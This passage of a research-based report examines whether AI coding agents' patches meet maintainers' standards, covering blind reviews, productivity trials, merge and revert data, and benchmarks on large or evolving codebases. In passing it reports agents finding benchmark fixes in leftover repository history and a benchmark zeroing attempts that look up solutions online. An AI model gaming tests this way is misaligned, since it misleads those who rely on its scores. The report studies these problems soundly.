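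The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches, of which maintainers accepted 32 (68%). The 95% Wilson interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised gap between 15 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is lower and the gap is smaller.

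METR also tried a less demanding standard. The maintainers had rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted a rating above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, but the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests. Rejections over small details therefore don't explain the gap.

### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors caused a meaningful share of the rejections. Those patches are false acceptances that better tests can catch, but better tests of behaviour would do little about wordy code.

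Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches faulty. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that earlier models had failed, but its code for those tasks was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

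METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests, but only about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than METR's usual ones, because the tasks in Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates, but this result depends heavily on the choice of models and projects. In the table, the gap is normalised in every row except the second, and standard errors are in brackets.

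| Patches included | Average gap, in points | How much faster test scores rose, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, without normalisation | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only from models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

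Every row shows a clear gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance, but the trend is much less certain. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark, the difference between their rates of improvement shrinks from 9.6 to 4.1 points per year, well within the margin of error. In scikit-learn, acceptance seems to have risen faster than test scores. METR says there is only weak evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly.

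### How much the objections matter

The comparison was unequal because the agents had one attempt at each task, whereas the human patches were finished versions, and human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments. METR acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The share of patches that are acceptable on the first attempt still matters to busy maintainers, though, because someone has to read the first version and write the comments.

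The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that many projects run on every pull request, because these checks can't run on old copies of the code. In normal work, a contributor could use the results to fix formatting errors before review, so some rejections for style may be artificial. But the checks might also have exposed faults that the maintainers missed. Letting the agents leave out tests made acceptance easier.

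The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the result now. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, came out in 2025. The Decoder quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take 10 to 20 months to close. This assumes that code quality improves as quickly as the ability to pass tests, and METR's data aren't enough to tell whether it does.

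### An earlier comparison on larger tasks

METR had already run a similar test on much larger changes. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and hypothesis, a Python testing library. On average, the human changes took the maintainers 1.3 hours and were more than 500 lines long, compared with about 17 lines for the Verified tasks in the later study.

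The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as is.

| Problem | In 11 patches that failed the tests | In 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
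| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

The passing patches had about as many problems outside the core function as the failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, roughly a third of the time the maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

The earlier study provides little evidence, because only four of the reviewed patches passed and METR's own staff judged them by comparing them with the human version. Large projects such as these also have stricter standards than most software. The later study is more reliable because it used maintainers and did not tell them who wrote each patch, but its tasks were much smaller. Neither study shows how often maintainers would accept a large change from a current model.

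### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, the source of the `LOG_WARNING()` task. Its maker, Cognition, worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks and wrote down what a patch needed before they would merge it. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

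The criteria cover several things that ordinary benchmarks ignore. For example, the tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, as fail-to-pass tests do. Other criteria limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.

In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By 5 October, LLM Reference listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the 100 hardest. The increase is large, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the later one is from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to attempts that unfairly look up the solution online.

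A score of 54.6 means at least 54.6% of the attempts met every blocker, because attempts that missed one scored zero and no attempt can score more than 100. If the criteria are right, a current model can often produce acceptable code for hard tasks without revision. But the maintainers wrote the criteria and did not review each patch, and a language model judges whether some of the criteria are met, which introduces errors. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin. FrontierCode is reasonable evidence that models are getting better at meeting maintainers' written standards, but weaker evidence of what maintainers would merge.

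### Whether the code saves developers time

An agent's patch can pass the tests and still save little time if it needs half an hour of repairs. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

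A follow-up trial with newer tools began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers (METR, 2026). For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR believes developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but doesn't know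 by how much.

Neither trial measured code quality directly. Time is an indirect measure at best, since poor code adds to it only if the developer notices and fixes the problem before finishing. Some developers in the second trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Part of any time saved or lost may therefore come from working to a different standard.

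### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of AI use with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. However, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, developers with AI tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those without. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

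Their explanation is that people still do the other work needed for a release, and AI can't easily replace it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where a value near zero means that one can hardly stand in for the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they show how a large increase in coding can have a small effect on finished software.

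That human effort could include reviewing and repairing poor code, deciding what to build, or testing it with customers. Commits and releases don't show which of these causes the gap between them, so the gap is weak evidence of how good the code is.

### What a merge means in practice

Merge rates seem to measure acceptance more directly, because someone approved every merged pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which popular projects accepted pull requests from agents less often than those from humans. Another study found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote themselves.

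Agents can appear to have a higher merge rate than humans when a comparison ignores differences between projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that define servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests whose submitters had not disclosed using an agent, compared with 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the human rate. Agents probably submit more of their work to repositories that merge almost everything.

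The person who approves the code is often the one who ran the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied fixes meant to make software faster and found that the person who ran the agent had merged the work in 81% of successful cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that of the agent-written pull requests in popular repositories that received any recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents.

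*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level.

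| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI use doesn't account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so even this figure may partly reflect other differences between them.

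He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by 6 points. Even a steady rate would be weak evidence of quality, because review became less thorough. Review may be getting less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter, found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

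Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests at the company fell slightly, but their number rose. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

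This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since code that broke the product immediately would probably have led to more reverts. But it wouldn't reveal a problem like a duplicated table of time units, which nobody reverts even though it makes the next change harder. He and his colleagues had no data on outages or maintainability, and damage that builds up over repeated changes could take longer to appear.

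The company's older code also benefited less. AI adoption raised the number of pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by about 12% in earlier ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

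## Why changes to large codebases are harder

The age and size of the code are two possible reasons why agents help less in some repositories than in others. Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but at most 14% of those in LoLBench, which uses very large open-source projects such as OpenJDK and Kubernetes. Codebase size may not account for the whole gap, because LoLBench's tasks also require much bigger changes and leave more of the work unexplained.

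### Three meanings of "large"

A task can be large because the existing codebase is big, because the change is big, or because the assignment leaves many decisions to the agent. Peng and colleagues measured all three for LoLBench and several other benchmarks, and the table gives the averages per task. A class is a named unit of code that groups related data and functions. The last column shows what share of the classes that need changes are named in the task description.

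| Benchmark | Existing code (lines) | Reference change (lines) | Files changed | Classes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 254,000 | 38 | 2.6 | 15.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 270,000 | 300 | 7.2 | 13.7% |
| DeepSWE | 67,000 | 1,670 | 11.6 | 31.8% |
| FeatureBench | 491,000 | 2,050 | 15.4 | 38.7% |
| LoLBench | 2,394,000 | 5,499 | 64.9 | 7.3% |

(Peng and colleagues count every line that a pull request inserts or deletes, which is probably why their figure for Pro is higher than the 107 lines that Deng and colleagues reported.)

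Verified's codebases are far too big for anyone to read in full, but the average fix changes only 38 lines. The average LoLBench task has about nine times as much existing code and requires a change about 145 times as large. DeepSWE's changes are 44 times as large as Verified's, even though its repositories are only about a quarter of the size.

The last column only roughly indicates how much a task's description omits. Issues in Verified rarely name the class that needs changing, but on average there is only one. The average LoLBench solution changes 40 classes, and the description omits about 37 of them.

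### What makes the work harder

Suppose the example `parse_duration` function belongs to a scheduling program with two million lines of code, and someone asks for it to accept durations in days. Changing the function takes a few lines, but other parts of the program may also need to change. A web form may have its own check on durations, the database may limit how long a job can last, and another module may assume that no job runs past midnight. The agent has to find these places before it can update them. Searching for `parse_duration` turns up the code that calls the function, but not the web form's check if it is written in another programming language.

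This search takes up much of an agent's effort. In *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific software, agents took at least 20 rounds of commands on nearly every task, and spent the early rounds exploring the repository, locating the problem and trying to reproduce it. On LoLBench, agents spent 60% of their turns finding code while writing a first solution, and 44% while repairing it.

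Agents have to search selectively on both LoLBench and Verified because the average repository in each is too large for a model that can take in a million tokens at once. At roughly ten tokens per line, Verified's average repository would come to about 2.5 million tokens and LoLBench's to about 24 million, so the model would see only about 4% of the LoLBench repository at once. On LoLBench, Opus 5 in Claude Code took in an average of about 107,000 tokens per turn, including its instructions and the results of earlier commands. Longer attempts also give early mistakes more time to affect later work.

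Dependencies between modules make a missed edit more damaging. Suppose an agent handles each necessary file correctly 95% of the time, and every file has to be right. Its chance of completing a change to n files is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three files but less than 4% for 65. For a 50% chance with 65 files, it would have to get each one right 98.9% of the time. An agent can therefore be just as reliable on each file and still fail much more often on larger changes. These figures aren't predictions, because real mistakes aren't independent and a good solution may not need every file that the human changed.

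Running the tests can reveal what the agent missed, but each run may take longer in a large project. Within LoLBench's six-hour limit, an agent could repeat a 20-second check more than 1,000 times, but a 20-minute build only 18 times. Some projects are also hard to build. Govulncheck, a security tool for Go, has to build a project before analysing it. When Shi and colleagues tried it on 30 cases, it completed only 19.

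Finally, large projects have unwritten conventions. In one example from *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, an agent documented a function correctly, but the reviewer pointed out that the project's users more commonly used a different version, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Reviewers named existing code outside the change in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests. The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, enough to raise a rate of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

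A bigger repository contains more names, so a comment is more likely to match one by accident. The study estimated how often this happens at each size and found that accidental matches didn't explain the increase. But most of the increase came between small and medium-sized repositories, and the estimates for repositories with more than about 3,000 code files were imprecise. Reviewers of human pull requests also made such comments more often in larger repositories, so human contributors need this kind of help too. The study compared different pull requests in different repositories, so something other than size could also explain the pattern.

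### How LoLBench works

LoLBench's tasks start from enhancement proposals, documents in which developers describe a feature and its general design before anyone builds it. One well-known proposal, PEP 617, called for a new parser in CPython, the standard implementation of Python. A parser works out the structure of a program's text. The proposal describes the new parser, but the developers still had to decide how to connect it to the rest of CPython without breaking anything.

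The agent receives a proposal, averaging about 5,000 words, and the code as it stood before the change. It has no internet access. Peng and colleagues used only proposals that led to exactly one merged pull request, which had to change at least 1,000 lines in at least 10 files. The 100 tasks come from 29 systems in eight programming languages, but CPython, OpenJDK and the data-processing system Apache Flink supply 45 of them. Only three tasks come from web frameworks, so the results may not apply to ordinary business software.

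The fail-to-pass tests use the software through its public interfaces, so a solution with a different internal structure can pass. This should prevent failures like the one in Pylint, where the hidden test imported a function that the issue never mentioned. A test could still require a detail that the proposal didn't specify.

To find gaps in the tests, Peng and colleagues had language models write 1,688 deliberately wrong versions of the reference solutions. One might use the wrong default value or leave out a feature. The original tests caught 61% of these versions. Language models then wrote 754 more tests, and the full set caught 96%. That figure overstates how thorough the tests are, because the models wrote most of the new tests to catch these same versions. A more independent measure is the share of each reference solution's lines that the fail-to-pass tests run, which rose from 60%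 to 78.5%.

### What the agents achieved

Across the 28 combinations of model and scaffold that Peng and colleagues tested, the best resolved rate was 14% and the median was 2%.

The results aren't much better with partial credit. Peng and colleagues linked each fail-to-pass test to a section of the proposal and counted a section as completed only if all its tests passed. Opus 5 in Claude Code did best on both measures, passing 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests and completing 26.3% of the sections. The median agent completed only 5.3% of the sections, so most agents were far from finishing rather than one test short.

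Opus 5 in Claude Code also passed only 73% of the pass-to-pass tests. A single mistake that stops a project from building can make all of a task's tests fail, and the average gives more weight to tasks with more tests, so this result doesn't mean that Opus 5 broke a quarter of the features in every system.

Peng and colleagues then tried to work out what had gone wrong in each failed attempt. Fixed rules looked for signs of trouble in finding, editing, checking and repairing code, and a language model judged whether the agent had misunderstood the request or planned badly. If an attempt had several problems, they divided the blame so that each failure counted once. Opus 5 in Claude Code had 80 failed attempts with usable records:

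| Stage | Failures attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant code | 25.1 |
| Editing | 18.1 |
| Checking the result | 13.8 |
| Repairing mistakes | 9.9 |
| Understanding the request | 6.9 |
| Planning | 6.2 |

Failing to find the code was also the most common type of failure for 19 of the 28 agents, and failing to edit it correctly was the most common for the other nine. In nearly all the failures to find the code, the agent had changed some of the right files but missed others.

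Their comparison of the agents' work with the reference solutions covers only files that already existed. Each agent opened between 46% and 86%, and edited at most 65%, of the files that the human developers had changed. The agent that opened 86% must therefore have left at least a fifth of the relevant files unedited after opening them. A better search tool would solve only part of the problem for such an agent, because the agent also has to recognise that a file needs changing.

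The analysis probably exaggerates how much was missed, because it treats the human solution as the right answer. An agent that chose a simpler design might need to edit fewer files. Leaving out a file may also have had nothing to do with the tests that failed. Supplying the missing information and running the agents again would better test whether its absence causes failures.

### Giving agents an outline of the solution

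Peng and colleagues did this with three agents. They expanded each proposal with a file tree, which lists the project's files in their folders, and a specification of the project's programming interfaces. Both were derived from the reference solution.

| Agent | Tasks resolved | Sections completed | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% → 34% | 26.3% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 72.7% |
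| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% → 25% | 13.6% → 32.8% | 28.6% → 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% → 17% | 4.0% → 17.7% | 18.3% → 31.6% |

The resolved rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, even though each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Opus 5 went from 14 solved tasks to 34, a gain of 20. In the least favourable case, it failed all 14 tasks it had solved before, so 48 tasks changed outcome. Chance could then easily produce a difference of about 14 tasks (2√48), which is still smaller than the gain.

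The repository, the requested feature and the tests were the same with and without the outline, so the size of the existing code can't explain why the outline made Opus 5 more successful. Opus 5 took about as many turns (168 with the outline and 166 without it) and cost about the same.

But besides locating existing code, the outline includes a file tree made from a finished solution, which shows what new files the developers created and how they divided the feature among them. The interface specification adds the names and inputs they chose. In the scheduling program, the outline might show a new file for time units and a function that both the web form and the database code call. The agent would then know where to work and how to avoid writing the same rule twice. The outline may also settle details that the tests require but the proposal left open.

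The experiment therefore can't separate the benefits of finding the right place in the code and receiving a good design. Its specification is also unusually good because it describes a solution that already passes the tests. A person writing a specification before the code exists might choose an interface that turns out not to work.

Even with this help, Opus 5 failed 66 of the 100 tasks. It presumably failed some because it is hard to write thousands of lines that work together, though the outline also left many decisions to the agent.

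### Strong agents on repositories of two million lines

If the amount of existing code were the main obstacle, agents should also do worse on large repositories when they don't have to change anything. Shi and colleagues' VEX-Bench allows a rough test of this, because agents only judge whether a known vulnerability in a library affects a project. In a large project, an agent may have to find a few calls to the library among hundreds of thousands of lines, then check whether an attacker could reach them.

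The benchmark's 75 cases come from 35 projects with codebases of about 10,000 to 4 million lines. Shi and colleagues sorted the cases by codebase size and calculated results for overlapping groups of 25, from a group at about 44,000 lines to one at about 1.9 million. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of affected projects that the agent identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. In the group with the largest codebases, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%, both slightly above their averages over all cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 83.2% in the group with the smallest codebases to 71.0% in the group with the largest.

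The agents also had to say why a project wasn't affected, for example because it never runs the vulnerable code. Their scores on this question were lower and varied more, especially in large repositories. Strong agents often reached the right verdict there but identified the exact reason less reliably.

These figures don't compare the same task across project sizes, because the larger projects have different vulnerabilities and are often written in a different programming language. The groups are also small. Only 29% of cases involve an affected project, so a typical group has about seven cases, and one extra miss lowers the group's identification rate by about 14 points. The groups also overlap, so the curve provides less evidence than its number of points suggests.

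Still, the result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that strong agents fail whenever a codebase reaches a million lines, but it doesn't show that they can change such a codebase. The agent can search for the library's name, and a correct verdict may depend on only a few places in the code, whereas a LoLBench solution may need matching edits in dozens of files.

An older result also suggests that size is not decisive. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the best agent resolved 22.96% of new issues from repositories that SWE-bench had already used, but only 18.89% from other repositories, even though these were generally smaller and simpler. The paper suggests that developers may have fitted their agents too closely to the SWE-bench repositories. The issues also differed between the two groups, so this is weak evidence that familiarity matters more than size.

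### Making one function faster, or the whole program

Even a short change can be hard if its effects spread. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up scientific Python software. The human solutions average only 38 lines, about the same as in Verified, but each task has an average of 265 performance measurements from different parts of the project. For example, storing the results of earlier calculations could speed up one operation and slow down another.

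For each measurement, the speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. An agent's advantage is its speedup minus the expert's, so a negative number means the expert did better. All seven combinations of model and scaffold made the software faster overall, but all had a negative advantage. The experts' overall speedup was 1.104, and the agents' ranged from 1.035 to 1.099.

Sehgal and colleagues then averaged the advantage by function, by class and by module. Most agents did comparatively better at the function level, and the researchers conclude that agents are better at local optimisation than at optimising a whole repository. Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold was a clear exception and did best at the module level.

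This comparison holds the task and the patch constant, because all three levels use the same measurements, but each level weights them differently. Suppose one module has nine functions on which the agent matches the expert, and another has a single function on which it is 0.10 behind. The average over the ten functions is −0.01, but the average over the two modules is −0.05. The agent looks worse at the larger scale without having attempted a larger change. The result therefore shows that agents' gains were uneven across the software, but it is weaker evidence that they find wide-ranging optimisation harder. The models also date from 2025, and the tests covered 108 of the 957 tasks.

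### Why repositories differ

Two repositories of the same size can treat an agent's work very differently. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests waited before someone, or an automatic rule, merged or closed them. He divided the variation in waiting time into variation between repositories (τ²) and variation among pull requests in the same repository (σ²). The share that lies between repositories is

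τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For agents' pull requests in 392 repositories, this share was 0.39, after adjusting for the pull request, the agent, and each repository's language, popularity, activity, size and age. Adding size and age to the calculation reduced the variation between repositories by less than 1%.

Russo also compared agents' and humans' pull requests in 280 repositories, with a more limited set of adjustments:

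| | Between repositories (τ²) | Within repositories (σ²) | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1.09 | 2.53 | 0.30 |
| Humans | 0.62 | 3.00 | 0.17 |

The variation between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). Both rows cover the same repositories but different pull requests, and agents may have received different kinds of work.

Waiting time is also a poor measure of how hard the code was to change. More than half of the merged agent pull requests in the wider dataset were merged within six minutes of being opened, so many of these waits probably reflect who was allowed to merge and how carefully anyone looked. *Merged, Not Measured* similarly found that the share of agents' performance fixes that maintainers merged rose from 33% to 84% with the repository's earlier merge rate for other agent pull requests, but it detected no such difference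 in the content of the fixes. Russo's measure of size was crude too, because he used disk space, which can include images and old versions as well as current code. His result is good evidence that repositories matter, but it can't rule out that large codebases make correct changes harder.

### Public and private code

Companies' own code could be harder for agents because models haven't seen it in training. SWE-bench Pro's private tasks, which use code bought from start-ups, seem to show a very large effect. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the benchmark's public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. They interpret the gap as a sign of how hard enterprise codebases are to navigate.

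Much of that gap may come from how the researchers ran the tests. In Deng and colleagues' launch announcement, GPT-5 scores only 23.3% on the public tasks. The paper mentions a limit of 50 turns per attempt, while the public leaderboard allows 250, so the paper's public and private scores may not come from matching runs. Claude Opus 4.1 has a much smaller gap in the announcement, scoring 22.7% on public tasks and 17.8% on private ones. With 731 public and 276 private tasks, that 4.9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

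If the gap is real, it could still have several causes. The private tasks differ from the public ones in other ways besides being secret, and start-ups' code isn't necessarily larger than public code. The public fixes may have been in a model's training data, and some agents found them in the repository history left in the public containers. The scores are also a year old, and models have since passed 80% on the public set.

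### How to test size on its own

LoLBench's outline experiment changes only how much an assignment leaves unspecified. None of the other comparisons isolates the amount of existing code or the size of the change.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of the codebase by giving agents the same tasks, with the same hidden tests, in pairs of repositories that differed in how clean the code was. Cleaner code modestly reduced the resources an agent used per task. The researchers chose the repositories and wrote all the tasks themselves, and they ran agents only in Claude Code, so the size of the reduction may differ elsewhere.

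A similar test of size could remove modules from the scheduling program that have nothing to do with durations. An agent would be asked to add days as a unit in both the full program and the smaller one. If it did equally well in both, the extra code would not be making the task hard. A second test would keep the full program and vary the request, from adding one unit to redesigning how every module handles time.

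The first test would be hard to run fairly. In a real system, it is often unclear which modules are unrelated, and removing one may also remove a dependency that the agent would have had to discover. The smaller program would then be easier for a reason other than its size.

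## Long projects and code that must keep changing

A coding project can be long even if it starts with no code. A team could have an agent build the scheduling program from nothing, adding durations in the first week, a web form in the second and a database a month later. At first the agent has no large codebase to search, but each addition has to work with all the code it has already written.

An early mistake can therefore last. Suppose the first version stores every duration as a number of seconds. That works until someone asks for jobs that last a month, since months have different lengths, and by then the form, the database and the reports use seconds. The agent may patch each of them with a special case, but that makes the next request harder. It may also lose track of a requirement from the first week, or stop as soon as its own checks pass. Most coding benchmarks can't measure how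 the agent's code harms later work, because nobody changes the code after grading it.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs and then extend them as new requirements arrive. Its 36 problems are split into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint covers text searches in Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. Later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

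Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, and the agent gets only the new requirements and its code from the previous checkpoint. It has to work out the earlier requirements from that code, as a new developer might. The hidden tests run the program from outside, so the agent can organise the code however it likes.

For five of the 15 models, the table shows the share of checkpoints at which the model passed each set of tests. Core tests cover behaviour that the requirements state or show in an example.

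| Model | All tests, including earlier ones | All new tests | New core tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

No model completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of these it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. The drop from core tests to all new tests was even larger, but it has a different cause. The non-core tests include cases that the agent has to infer, so some may be stricter than the requirements justify. The models tested predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

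### Measuring verbosity and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measured two ways in which the code got worse. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = (flagged or duplicated lines) / (all lines)

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of branches in a function. Each function gets a mass:

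mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the scheduling program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 16, and two functions with 25 lines and a CC of 4 each. The long function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and the short ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. Splitting the long function into four short ones with a CC of about 5 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if the code was no easier to understand.

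Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the program's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

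For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 randomly chosen commits each.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Per step, the agents' verbosity grew about 7 times as fast as the repositories', and their erosion about 5 times as fast. But a step for an agent is a whole batch of new requirements, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain one small edit or several hundred. Both measures are shares, and a share changes more easily in a small new program than in a framework with two million lines. The ratios therefore don't show how much faster agents' code deteriorates per feature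 or per hour of work. To measure that, people would have to build the same 36 programs.

The difference in average levels is harder to dismiss, though a high score doesn't always mean the code is bad. The popular machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate but similar implementation for each model family.

### Whether these measures predict the cost of maintenance

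The agents' average cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the first checkpoint and the last. Messier code could explain this, but so could longer code or harder requirements. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several measures of the code at one checkpoint predicted the agent's cost and pass rate at the next:

| Measure | Correlation with next cost | Correlation with next pass rate |
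|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Share of duplicated code | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Highest CC of any function | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Lines of code | 0.50 | −0.21 |

Erosion explains about 3% of the variation in the next checkpoint's cost (0.17²) and almost none of the variation in its pass rate. Line count predicts both better, but that may be partly because programs grow as a problem goes on and later requirements may be harder.

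An experiment with prompts gives another reason to doubt that erosion makes later changes much more expensive. Instructions to avoid common kinds of bad code reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the average cost per checkpoint rose from $1.51 to $1.68, and the number of fully passed checkpoints fell from 29 to 18. The instructions also asked for extra work, such as documentation, which could have hidden a saving. In most cases the code started out cleaner but deteriorated about as fast as without the instructions.

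These are all costs of running an agent. Nobody measured how long a person would take to change the same programs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* found that cleaner code modestly reduced the resources agents used, so the idea behind the measures is plausible. But there is no evidence that code with twice the erosion costs twice as much to maintain.

### Whole programs from different starting points

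Other benchmarks have an agent build a whole program, and they differ mainly in what they give it.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What the hidden tests check |
|---|---|---|
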